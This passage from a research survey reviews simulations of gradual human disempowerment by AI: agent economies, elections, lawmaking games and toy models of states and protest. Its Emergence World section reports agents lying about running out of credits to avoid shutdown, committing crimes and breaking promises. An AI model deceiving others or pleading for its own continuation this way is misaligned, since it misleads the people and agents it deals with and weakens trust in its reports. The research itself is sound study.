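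Because the design is hybrid, a modeller can replace the language models with simple rules and run the same market again. Rule-based runs take little enough compute to repeat many times, so Dave and colleagues use them for statistics and use the few language-model runs mainly to read the agents' reasoning. The customers' needs are also explicit numbers, so a modeller could change them by an exact amount to apply the rerun measure of influence, though Dave and colleagues do not. The measure would be much harder to apply if language models played the customers, because rewriting a prompt to say that someone cares "somewhat more" about safety changes their preferences by an unknown amount.

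*EconAI* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose how willing each household is to work and what share of its money it spends. Equations determine output, prices and wages. If households want 120 units of goods and only 100 are available, the imbalance is the shortfall divided by demand, 20/120, or about 0.17. Prices and wages then rise by random amounts whose upper limit is proportional to that imbalance. Wages therefore follow demand even if no employer decides to raise them. Another formula can cut a pessimistic household's spending and increase its willingness to work, so a slump in this economy would come from both that formula and the language model's choices.

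Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that the simulated environment, including who sees which information, who acts first and which actions are available, can dominate the results even when researchers treat it as a technical detail. These settings may matter more than anything the agents say to each other. The argument is especially relevant to simulations of AI and human influence. For example, if the code makes firms adopt any AI system that is cheaper than staff, adoption will follow price regardless of what the simulated managers say.

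### When one model plays both the person and the AI

Suppose a simulated AI adviser recommends pension plans in a thousand conversations, and the simulated customers accept 95 per cent of the recommendations. If one language model plays both parties, this result could mean that people will defer to AI, or equally that the model tends to accept arguments it generated itself. An adviser built on the same model as the customer is also likely to predict the customer's replies unrealistically well.

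The modeller can make the two roles differ in several ways.

| | A simulated person | A simulated AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Wants income, health and standing for itself and its family | Pursues what its owner or user has asked for |
| Information | Sees nearby events and the news | Sees complete transaction records |
| Speed | Makes a few decisions a day | Makes hundreds of decisions a day |
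| Copying | Exists once | Runs in as many copies as its operator pays for |
| Rights | Can vote, own property and go to court | Can act only on someone's behalf |
| Human data | Has to match what real people do | Needs no such match |

These entries are starting points that a modeller may want to vary, for example by letting AI systems own property in the last two centuries of a long simulation. Goals need particular care, because different job titles do not give agents different interests. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent has its own objective only if it can pursue that objective against the interests of others or of the whole system. By this test, two traders who both want profit have their own objectives, but a planner and a reviewer working on the same software do not. An AI system that serves only its owner's interests can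 still contribute to gradual disempowerment.

The simulation program can enforce differences in information, speed, copying and rights. Dave and colleagues divide information into what everyone can see, what one organisation can see and what is stored only in the program. The program can also run AI agents more often than simulated people, or let an operator start new copies, as in AI-Work. These limits hold even if the language model doesn't follow its instructions, so they are more dependable than a prompt telling it to be slow or poorly informed.

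Human data is the hardest to supply. Liu and colleagues draw their households' ages from the American census and fit their earnings to tax filings. This makes the ages and incomes realistic, but the agents may still choose as the language model would, rather than as real people of that age and income would. *AIvilization v0* (2026) instead involves real people, who steer their agents through the agents' memories while the agents work and trade in a shared economy. The agents then act on human wishes, but the language model still makes most of the detailed decisions, and players who can lose only their savings in a game may be less careful than people who could lose their home.

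Agents that run on the same model share whatever it learned in training, even when some stand for people and others for AI systems. This includes its factual knowledge, how readily it compromises and which arguments change its answers. Researchers can test how much this matters by swapping models. Suppose model A plays everyone, and the simulated people hand over 70 per cent of their decisions within ten years. Using model B for only the AI systems might change that figure to 68 per cent, while using it for only the people might change it to 40 per cent. The original result would then depend mostly on how willingly model A delegates when playing a person. Similar results from A and B would be more reassuring but not conclusive, because developers train their models on much of the same text.

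The words "human" and "AI" in the prompts may affect the result. Language models are trained on many stories in which machines take over, and may act them out when told that they are playing a machine. A modeller can check this by removing both words from the prompts while leaving goals, information, speed and rights unchanged. If the agents standing for people then keep much more of their influence, the original result came partly from the labels.

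### The Pokhara town economy

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, provide some of the most detailed evidence on how language-model agents handle money. They placed 100 agents on a map of Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 places and 3,981 priced menu items. The agents work shifts, buy food and pay each other, and some own businesses and can change their prices and wages. Each agent sees only what is within 80 metres and chooses from 19 actions. Regmi and colleagues accepted 91 of 98 runs, containing 2.44 million decisions. Most runs lasted two simulated weeks, but four lasted 12 weeks and one lasted 26. A separate program checked that the change in each agent's balance matched that agent's transactions.

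The main experiment varied how often tourists arrived, from one every two hours to six an hour. The table gives the averages in Nepalese rupees. The third row is revenue minus tourists' spending, calculated from the first two rows.

| | 0.5 tourists an hour | 6 tourists an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Spending by tourists | 87,639 | 1,133,633 | 12.9 |
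| Remaining revenue | 201,731 | 203,374 | 1.01 |
| Businesses that sold anything | 304 | 458 | 1.5 |
| Revenue per active business | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

When the number of tourists increased twelvefold, revenue rose to 4.62 times its original level, while wages stayed flat. Almost all of the additional revenue came from tourists. In a real town, some of it would reach waiters and cooks, who would spend it in other shops, but in the simulation local spending hardly changed. Regmi and colleagues also report that the wealth held by businesses rose from 9.8 to 14.9 million rupees over the same increase in tourists. This rise in wealth is about five times the additional revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures.

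Wages fell from 90 to 20 per cent of revenue as owners left pay and prices as they were, using the action that sets a price about 18 times in a run of 28,000 actions. The fall resembles the declining labour share in the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, but no machine replaced anyone in this town. Workers also had little chance to ask for more pay. Between 94 and 97 per cent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could be in, and all 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation failed too. These failures make the simulation a poor test of wage bargaining.

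A second experiment gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. When the run ended 13 simulated days later, they still held 96.7 per cent of it. Two calculations suggest that they spent 3 to 4 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas Regmi and colleagues give a range of 20 to 50 per cent for human households. The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat, since one of the human studies, on American tax rebates, measured spending over three months. Still, the agents seem to have had little inclination to buy anything, attempting fewer than one purchase per agent per day in a typical run.

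The length of the run changed the conclusion about inequality. After two weeks, the correlation between agents' starting and final wealth ranks was 0.964. The rich had almost all stayed rich, and someone who stopped there could easily have concluded that wealth ranks in this economy were fixed. The correlation was 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26. These three figures come from nine runs, four runs and one run respectively. The drop from two to 12 weeks is still convincing, because all four 12-week runs had lower correlations than all nine two-week runs, which would happen by chance only once in 715 cases. One 26-week run is not enough to show whether ranks usually keep shifting at that rate.

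Regmi and colleagues then replaced the language model, Alibaba's Qwen, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in nine matched pairs of runs. Every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth fell by 23 per cent, and 62 per cent more agents moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking. Some of this may reflect mistakes rather than different economic preferences, because failed economic actions also more than doubled.

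Removing the agents' memory, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the economy. This is only weak evidence that memory is unimportant, because with six pairs of runs, the test could detect a change only if all six moved in the same direction. Agents with a memory also used it only about once a day each, so taking it away removed little. A control experiment that rearranged where agents and places were linked changed the rate of failed economic actions by 15.5 per cent, more than removing memory did.

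The same language model can stand for people or for AI systems, which makes the study's results hard to interpret. If the agents stand for the people of Pokhara, their failure to spend or adjust wages is a defect, and Regmi and colleagues suggest fixing it before anything else. If they stand for AI systems that run businesses, the same behaviour is a worrying finding, because customers' money would pile up in firms whose managers never considered raising pay. Regmi and colleagues compare the agents with human households but also draw lessons for putting AI in economic roles. They do not measure human influence, nor do they test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would be enough to change the result.

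### Emergence World and Agentopia

Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI avoid part of this ambiguity by studying AI agents as AI agents. They built five copies of a town with more than 40 locations and over 120 possible actions, and put ten agents in each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four. The agents had the same roles, resources and rules in every town. They needed energy to survive, and could vote on proposals and read real news. The researchers measured eleven features of each society, including survival, crime, deception, friendships, inequality and public writing. The towns contained no people, so none of these features measures human influence.

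DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026), a Chinese article about the experiment, gives crime totals for all five towns. The table's figures for survivors and confirmed deceptions come from Akkil and colleagues.

| Language model | Survivors out of 10 | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
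| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| All four | 3 | 352 | 12 |

The Grok town died out within four days after a wave of violence. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but failed to collect enough energy, and all died. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. In most of these, an agent claimed that it had run out of credits and would shut down without help, when the town's accounts showed that it had credits left. Akkil and colleagues confirmed the lies by checking another model's accusations against those accounts. In the mixed town, only 12 of 28 accusations were confirmed, and some of the rejected ones concerned agents who had truthfully reported a theft.

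Akkil and colleagues conclude that rule-breaking depends on the language model, not the role. When Claude played the "risk researcher", 0.07 per cent of the agent's actions broke a rule, compared with 3.6 per cent when Grok played it. This casts doubt on whether a paragraph of biography can make a language model act convincingly as a pensioner or trade unionist. The mixed town complicates the conclusion, however, because agents there behaved very differently even when they shared a model. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the paper's own count, and the third committed three. The paper counts only crimes that succeeded, which may be why its total is lower than DeepTech's.

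An agent's neighbours may also affect its behaviour. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions when they lived only with each other, but in 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. They also argue that Claude agents were influenced for the worse and began to break rules, but this rests on three offences in 8,168 actions. The published figures come from one run per town, though Emergence AI reports in its own account, *Emergence World*, that it ran each version several times and the overall pattern stayed the same. The experiment also used cheap versions of the models rather than the developers' best. DeepTech points out that Emergence AI sells formal safety controls for AI agents, which is the remedy it recommends in light of the experiment.

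Fifteen days is short for a process that might take decades. *Agentopia* (2026) simulates ten years in the lives of 100 agents, who make friends, pursue goals and try to meet their needs. They write weekly diaries and revise their profiles yearly. The study measures a "life reward", a score designed to resemble human well-being, and uses it to select good examples for training the underlying model. The trained model scored 15.6 per cent higher on a separate test of role-playing, and the agents' well-being in the simulation also improved.

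One run of *Agentopia* simulates a decade in limited detail. It makes 567,000 calls to the language model, or about 1.6 per agent per simulated day, whereas the Pokhara agents took around 20 actions a day. The run still uses 13.7 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), compared with 21.5 billion for all 91 Pokhara runs together. Running Agentopia 30 times to see how much its histories vary would therefore use about 19 times as many tokens as the entire Pokhara study. *Agentopia on a Consumer GPU* (2026) reports three smaller runs on a laptop, each with five agents and lasting between 50 and 52 simulated weeks.

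Agentopia also does not measure wages, prices or who controls decisions, so its length does not make it a simulation of gradual disempowerment. *A Multi-Timescale Recursive Self-Improvement Engine for Open-Ended Persona Growth* (2026) notes another limit, which is that Agentopia's social feedback comes from AI models. An agent that learns to be liked in this society is learning to please other language models. If the designers of a longer simulation trained their simulated people this way, those people might get along with AI systems far better than real people would.

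### AI agents that bargain for people

Experiments with real people remove the need to simulate what people want. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that Anthropic ran a one-week market in December 2025 for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. Claude interviewed the participants about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then did all the negotiating. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees actually exchanged the goods.

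Anthropic also secretly tested whether the agent's quality mattered. ForkLog describes four parallel versions of the market, only one of which determined the real exchanges. In two versions, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, Anthropic randomly assigned participants either Opus or the weaker Haiku 4.5. According to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, Opus agents completed about two more deals on average, sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less. The average deal was worth about $22, so the better agent earned or saved its user more than a tenth of that price.

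People with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. This is not very surprising, because a participant who sold a lamp for $20 had no way of knowing that another agent would have got $23. The group was also small and self-selected, and the stakes were low. But the result matters for the hypothesis, because complaints, regulation and consumer refusal can slow a loss of influence only if people realise they are losing something. In ordinary life, no parallel market would reveal the loss. However, Project Deal measures an advantage of some people over others, not a transfer of influence from people to AI.

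An agent can also serve its user badly by choosing too quickly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) simulated markets in which AI agents act for both customers and businesses. Microsoft's page for the open-source platform lists consumer welfare, fairness and resistance to manipulation among its measures. The best models came close to the ideal outcome for customers, but only when the search for suitable businesses worked perfectly, and results got much worse as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality.

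These were 2025 models, and newer ones may be more likely to wait and compare offers. If they are not, customers could lose influence over a market even though every purchase still began with a human request. Suppose diners started to care much more about good food, but their agents kept accepting the first restaurant that replied. The change would barely affect which restaurants survived, so the influence score would be close to zero. A cook who answered messages between courses would also lose orders to a rival whose AI agent replied immediately.

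## Modelling governments, rules and public resistance

In a simulation, a vote or an office becomes a working institution when its outcome changes what agents can do next, for example by determining who gets work, who pays tax or which actions the program allows. If the program never uses the results of a simulated parliament's votes, the agents in it can debate for years without affecting anything, and someone reading the transcripts could easily think they have influence when they don't.

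### Elections with and without power

In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) compared worlds where an elected leader had power with worlds where the leader had none. Each world contained six language-model agents, which started with 38 units of energy and used three a day to stay active, plus a little for every call to the language model. They gained energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three puzzles were available each day. The agents could talk, vote, stand for office and give each other energy. In six of the 12 worlds in the main experiment, the elected leader decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the agents held the same elections, but the program handed out the puzzles at random.

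Giving leaders real power made the agents less equal. The study's measure of differentiation, which averages the Gini coefficients for puzzles received and energy held, was 0.085 higher under powerful leaders. Most of the increase came from energy, whose Gini rose by 0.149, compared with 0.020 for puzzles. But these worlds also had, on average, 2.7 fewer days on which the puzzles went unassigned, and the longest time that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter.

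The sample of twelve worlds is small. Zhang and Shang checked all 400 ways of relabelling the worlds as powerful or powerless, and ten produced a difference at least as large as the one observed. That gives a p-value of 0.025, exactly the threshold they had registered in advance. The effect was 0.122 with GPT agents and 0.047 with DeepSeek agents, so its size is less certain than its direction.

The agents' politics also changed when leaders had power. Candidates made ten promises of work and completed three exchanges of work for votes, while neither happened in the worlds with figurehead leaders. In one world, a candidate promised a rival a puzzle in return for support, won, gave all three puzzles to others and later admitted breaking the promise. Agents still competed for the office when Zhang and Shang replaced the political vocabulary with neutral symbols, so the power to allocate work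 mattered more than the political labels.

These worlds contained no people, so they do not measure human influence, but their design would suit a model that did. The figurehead is in the same position as Duvenaud's monarch. A modeller could check whether simulated voters have also become figureheads by rerunning a late year with the election result ignored. If nothing else changes, elections had already stopped affecting what happens in the simulation by that year.

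### The same agents under different rules

Small changes to the rules can matter as much as who holds office. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, kept the values, costs and instructions of four buyers and four sellers the same and changed only the trading rules. The goods were worth 100, 90, 70 and 50 to the buyers and cost the sellers 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible total gain was 120, from three trades. Four language models each played ten markets of five periods under every rule.

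| Rule | How a trade happens | Share of possible gain | Trades per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | The program matches sealed bids and asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offers | Sellers name prices and buyers choose | 66.5% | 1.52 |
| Posted bids | Buyers name prices and sellers choose | 66.2% | 1.41 |
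| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 1.91 |

Buyers received 83.7 per cent of the gains when sellers named the prices, but only 14.3 per cent when buyers did. The agents who named prices tended to make generous offers. If a modeller used the buyers to represent people and the sellers to represent AI companies, the people would look prosperous or exploited depending on which side named the prices. That choice might be mentioned only briefly in an appendix.

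The rules also changed which language model seemed most capable. Gemini achieved 100 per cent of the possible gain in the call market and 35.2 per cent in the continuous double auction, whereas Claude Sonnet achieved 63.8 and 81.4 per cent respectively. Chupilkin tested one small market rather than a government, and the percentages will not carry over to other settings. But the experiment is good evidence that modellers should vary the institutions in a simulation as routinely as they vary the random seed.

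### Agents that write their own laws

The rules stayed the same throughout both experiments. People who are losing influence might respond by changing the rules, so a long simulation must let agents do this too. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) adds lawmaking to GovSim, a game that Giorgio Piatti and colleagues released in 2024. In GovSim, agents share a fishery and must limit their catch to sustain it. Most language models in the original game overfished until the fishery collapsed.

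In Rehm's version, five agents fish for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double after each round, up to the lake's capacity. Every agent needs seven fish a round and leaves the game for good if its catch and savings fall short. After fishing, agents can propose laws as short computer programs. The software tests each law on a copy of the world, shows the agents a preview and puts it to a majority vote. An approved law runs automatically every round and can limit catches, move savings, and fine or expel agents.

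The table shows how often a community lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expulsion does not count as starvation. Each percentage comes from 40 runs, with five seeds for each of eight language models.

| Lake | Sustainable catch | Fish needed | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abundant | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Shrinking | falls to 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Too small | falls to 28 | 35 | 0% | 2.5% |

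Lawmaking seems to have helped when resources were sufficient, but even this result is uncertain. The p-value is 0.035 before correction and 0.211 after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons. Lawmaking had no clear benefit under scarcity.

The smallest lake can feed four agents, since four times seven is 28. The agents often saw that they could reduce how many members needed food. Bills to expel a named member made up 16.9 per cent of all proposals in the main runs, but only 1.6 per cent of these expulsion bills passed. Many were also more drastic than necessary. In the smallest lake, 91 of the 118 expulsion bills would have removed two or more members at once.

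Rehm then tried three changes in the smallest lake. Letting one agent enact laws without a vote raised survival from 2.5 to 15 per cent, which could be due to chance. Giving the agents more time to reason raised it to 27.5 per cent, but every surviving community had expelled someone. A shared treasury of 100 units also raised it to 27.5 per cent, and ten of the 11 surviving communities kept all five members. The treasury could have covered the final shortfall of seven fish a round for the entire game. Most communities with a treasury still failed, because the money helped only if the agents passed a law to distribute it and did not overfish.

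Votes depended heavily on the preview of a law's effects. Rehm edited one law from a run to expel someone either immediately or in a later round. The law won 8 per cent of votes when the preview named the victim and 55 per cent when the expulsion was delayed and the preview showed no effect. Most voters had understood the delayed version, since two thirds mentioned the expulsion in their reasons. Laws that transfer authority to AI could pass in the same way. For example, if a law abolished human review once AI handled 90 per cent of cases, its preview would show no effect while AI handled 60 per cent.

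Rehm's voters were language models, however, and their principles were easy to change. Under severe scarcity, adding one sentence to the prompt about duty to the community made them accept their own expulsion 91 per cent of the time, while a sentence about self-interest reduced this to 2.5 per cent. A modeller who uses such agents as citizens could therefore make the electorate self-sacrificing or selfish by changing one line of the prompt.

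### A state that lives on AI income

None of these small societies has a government that needs taxes, so they can't be used to test whether a state that gets its income from AI would neglect its citizens, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Testing that would require a simulation in which the economy and the state change each other during the run.

The following invented model reduces the link to two quantities. *A* is AI's share of the economy and also, if all income pays the same rate of tax, of government revenue. *R* is the state's responsiveness to its citizens, from 0 to 1. People want AI's share to be *W*, while competition between firms pushes it towards 1. Each year:

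*A*(next) = *A* + 0.1 × [*RW* + (1 − *R*) − *A*]

*R*(next) = *R* + 0.1 × [*v* + (1 − *v*)(1 − *A*) − *R*]

Under the first rule, AI's share moves a tenth of the way towards a compromise between what people want and full automation. The more responsive the state, the closer the compromise is to what people want. Under the second rule, the state's responsiveness moves a tenth of the way towards a level that depends on how much revenue still comes from people. The constant *v* is the responsiveness that courts, elections and the habits of officials would preserve if no revenue came from people.

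Suppose AI's share is 30 per cent, which is the share people want, and the state starts out fully responsive.

| *v* | AI's share after 20 years | After 100 years | In the long run | Long-run responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 85% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 42% | 65% | 68% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 37% | 46% | 46% | 0.77 |

With *v* at zero, people lose all influence over AI's share, even though it started exactly where they wanted it. The state becomes slightly less responsive, AI's share rises above 30 per cent, and the state then depends on its citizens a little less. After 20 years the three countries still look fairly similar, so it would be hard to tell from early data which of them was heading for a complete loss of influence.

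The middle row also shows a weakness in the rerun measure of influence. If people had wanted 31 per cent instead of 30, AI's share would have settled about one percentage point higher. That gives an influence score of about 1, even though AI's share is 38 points above what people want. Modellers who use the measure should therefore also report how far outcomes are from what people want.

The rules are an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, but history could inform *v*. The closest precedent is states that depend on oil income, often called rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples of governments that get most of their income from oil and so have little incentive to look after their people. It adds that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia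 and Oman, where average incomes are high by world standards. These two countries make the comparison more useful, because they show that a state can make its citizens comfortable without giving them much say.

Norway is a counterexample. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) cites its oil fund as a case where a capable state turned concentrated income into a public asset. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that *v* depends on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

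To estimate *v*, researchers could compare how closely policy follows public opinion in countries with different shares of oil revenue. Jumps in the world oil price would be especially useful, because few governments control them. The estimate might be too optimistic for AI, because an oil state still needs human soldiers, police and clerks, who can refuse orders, and AI could replace them. The comparison also assumes that the government collects the new income. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* notes that countries hosting AI companies can tax their profits more easily than countries that import the services. An importing country could lose taxes on wages without gaining much from AI, leaving its government poor rather than independent. Wossnig's results on taxing AI income assume a government able and willing to impose the taxes.

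### A race between AI labs and lawmakers

One attempt to model the economy and politics together focuses on the concentration of power in AI labs. Its author submitted it to LessWrong, a discussion forum, but an automated filter rejected the post under a ban on AI-assisted writing. The model uses equations for whole groups, so it is not agent-based. It also covers only one part of human influence, because power held by the people who run the labs is still human power.

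The labs' share of power grows with their lead in capability, the value of the work they automate and their share of the market. Three quantities describe society's response. Public awareness follows visible unemployment after 1.5 years, and policy follows awareness after a further 2.5. The labs' growing lobbying power, or "elite capture", then weakens the policy:

net reaction = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

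With the standard settings, the time for effective intervention runs out around 2027. The labs reach 60 per cent of power, which the author treats as a crisis, in about 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers. The net reaction is below 8 per cent in every case.

The labs' lead grows through a multiplier for feedback in AI research. The author supports this multiplier with measurements of rapid progress, including an estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. But these figures describe the frontier as a whole, and the model needs evidence that the leader's capability doubles faster than its rivals'. If a leader and a rival both double their capability every seven months, the ratio between them stays the same, but if the leader takes six months and the rival eight, the ratio grows almost sixfold in five years.

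The 2027 deadline also depends heavily on the assumed delays, which total four years and are subtracted from 2031. The same calculation gives deadlines of 2034 and 2037 in the slower scenarios. The author bases the policy delay on two laws that took four and six years, yet sets it at 2.5 years. The data on elite capture cover the rise in AI companies' lobbying spending, but not how much protection each extra dollar removes. The post says that the net reaction can become negative, but its formula allows this only if capture exceeds 100 per cent.

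The author acknowledges some of this, calling the 60 per cent threshold a modelling choice and elite capture the least well-grounded part. The author also puts the chance of a stable autocracy within 20 years at 55 to 65 per cent, but this is a personal judgement, not a model output. The model usefully illustrates that passing a law is different from constraining a company, and a simulation should represent both.

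### Would people resist?

That model may make people aware too late, because their awareness begins with unemployment. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, argues that workers can lose power well before they lose their jobs, for instance when software monitors them or when their employer compares their pay with the price of automation. Political conflict can start then, before there are any losses to compensate.

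Jedlička also argues that people may act on what they expect AI to do. He calls the result a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the anticipation of very advanced AI, before the technology exists. It could redirect or even stop AI development. This part of his critique most directly challenges gradual scenarios, because they usually assume that the technology changes first and society responds.

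Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on AI. He expects stronger resistance this time partly because many of the threatened workers are skilled professionals who may be better at organising. Whether the public blames AI for a layoff matters more than whether AI caused it. People whose livelihoods depend on AI could form an opposing bloc, so AI might divide society instead of uniting it in resistance.

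These examples are stronger evidence that people will resist than that they will succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order. He also acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider revolt, although they assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would contain it.

Two of the original authors had discussed resistance at more length before Jedlička's critique appeared. In the interview with Wiblin, recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud predicted a lot of protest. He argued that states can tolerate road blockades while most people have jobs to go to, but not if 30 or 40 per cent of the population has nothing else to do. He expected states to respond by restricting civil liberties, and said they would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. He also expected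 politicians to promise to protect jobs and then find that competition left them no workable way to do so.

Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025) responds to the hope that some other part of society will step in. People tell him that the state will redistribute income and, when he doubts the state, that democratic culture will hold it accountable. He writes that each answer is reasonable alone, but that all these systems are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

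The two sides disagree more about what protest can achieve than about whether people will protest. Duvenaud's argument is plausible for a state that has already automated its police and army, but weaker for the years before that, when soldiers can still refuse orders and a general strike can still close the ports. Jedlička's case is strongest in those earlier years, but he does not explain how to model the mechanisms he describes.

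### Putting protest, regulation and refusal into a model

A simple rule for protest gives each agent a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before it joins. In a well-known example from 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter described 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second follows and eventually everyone joins. If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the protest ends with one participant. Two almost identical societies can therefore have very different histories, and a modeller needs many runs to find out how often a revolt occurs.

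The thresholds should depend on more than income. *What is Work For?* (2026) cites evidence that people who lose income to trade or automation move towards populist parties, and that generous welfare did not clearly soften this backlash in the past. A rule that ends all anger once a basic income replaces lost wages would therefore be too simple. The thresholds should also depend on attitudes to work. In the study's survey, workers who see their job mainly as a source of pay were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's politics, and those who value status were the least likely.

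A simulation also needs to track how many people resist separately from how much leverage they have. If people do 60 per cent of the work, a strike by one worker in 20 stops about 3 per cent of output. If they do only 5 per cent, a strike by half of them stops 2.5 per cent. A simulation that measured only the share of workers on strike would show a tenfold rise in resistance, even though the strike stopped less output.

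The invented state from earlier shows how much the outcome depends on whether protest keeps its force. Suppose that *v* is zero and that protest adds *m*(*A* − *W*) to the level towards which responsiveness moves, so that people protest more as AI's share rises above what they want. With *m* at 0.3, AI's share settles at 71 per cent instead of 100. Now suppose that protest loses its force as the state needs people less, and multiply the added term by 1 − *A*. With the same *m*, AI's share again climbs to 100 per cent, and protest can prevent this only if *m* is above about 0.61. Jedlička's optimism fits the first version and Duvenaud's pessimism the second. Running both is more informative than choosing one, because tuning *m* cannot settle a disagreement about the model's structure.

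Modellers need to treat regulation the same way as an elected office. A ban has to remove an action from an agent's list or attach a penalty to it, with some chance that inspectors notice a violation. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) treats the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, as an example of organised citizens bringing public argument back into automated administration. A court stopped the system in 2020. A modeller could represent this as a series of steps in which affected people find each other, raise money, sue and win with some probability, after which the agency can no longer use the system. The campaign would still fail if the agency could ignore the court or switch to a replacement under another name the next month.

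Refusal works through individual choices. Customers can pay more for a human service, workers can decline to train an AI system, and officials can insist on reading a file themselves. In the program, each refusal lowers the delegation level or moves spending, so its effect depends on how much spending and work people still control. It also depends on whether a human alternative still exists. A patient can refuse an AI diagnosis only while some clinic still employs a doctor, and each patient who accepts an AI diagnosis makes it harder for that clinic to stay open.

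## Fitting the models to data

In the invented model of the state, the constants *v* and *m* determine whether people keep any influence over AI's share of the economy, but both are made-up numbers. Calibration replaces such numbers with values that make the model's output match data. A simulation of human influence needs a starting population, parameters that govern how agents change, and a future path for AI capability.

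Suppose a simulation of accountants starts in 2026. Surveys can show how many accountants there are, what they earn and how much of their work they already hand to AI. No survey reports how fast they lose skill, so the modeller has to infer that rate from how their skills have changed. There is no data on future AI capability. Getting one of these right is no evidence that the others are right, so a model with perfect data on accountants in 2026 can still have the wrong rate of skill loss.

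### Describing the starting population

Most agent-based models of whole economies start their agents in random states and aim to reproduce stylised facts, such as a realistic spread of firm sizes. This is enough to simulate a plausible generic economy, but not a particular one. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (*Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, 2023) instead represented every person and firm in Austria with an agent. They used national accounts, census data and business registers to make the model's GDP and industry sizes exactly match those of a chosen quarter.

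Censuses often publish totals for age and for education but not for every combination of the two. Modellers fill the gap by reweighting a pool of individual records until it matches the published totals, a method called iterative proportional fitting. In the following invented example, the pool contains 100 people. In the census, 40 per cent of the population is young and 30 per cent has a degree.

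| | Pool | After matching age | After matching education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 30 | 20 | 17.1 |
| Young non-graduates | 30 | 20 | 21.5 |
| Older graduates | 10 | 15 | 12.9 |
| Older non-graduates | 30 | 45 | 48.5 |

Matching education has pushed the young share down to 38.7 per cent, so the program corrects age again, then education, until both match the targets. The link between age and education still comes from the pool. Young people's odds of having a degree stay three times those of older people at every stage, whether or not that is true in the country itself.

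The method also does not correct biases in traits it does not target. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a platform for simulating societies with language-model agents, draws on about ten million profiles from X and the Chinese platform RedNote and reweights them in this way. Heavy users of social media may well trust software more than other people of the same age and education. If so, a simulation of delegation built on such a pool would start with people too willing to delegate, even if the pool matched every published total.

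### Estimating the parameters

The simplest way to set a parameter is to use a published estimate, as Wossnig does for households' investment returns. In the simulated economy without taxes, the richest 1 per cent then hold about 24 per cent of the wealth and the richest tenth about 53 per cent, close to the figures for advanced economies. This is a useful check because the wealth shares are not inputs. However, nobody has published estimates of many of the parameters that matter for human influence, so modellers have to infer them from the model's output.

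The method of simulated moments does this by comparing summary figures, called moments, from the data and the model. Take the invented model of 1,000 firms, in which a firm delegates more when AI would have been cheaper than staff. The modeller does not know how large each increase in delegation should be, or how much cheaper AI has to be before firms react. Write *θ* for a setting of both parameters, *m*(*θ*) for the moments the model produces with it, and *g* for the list of gaps between these and the real moments. The method looks for the *θ* that minimises

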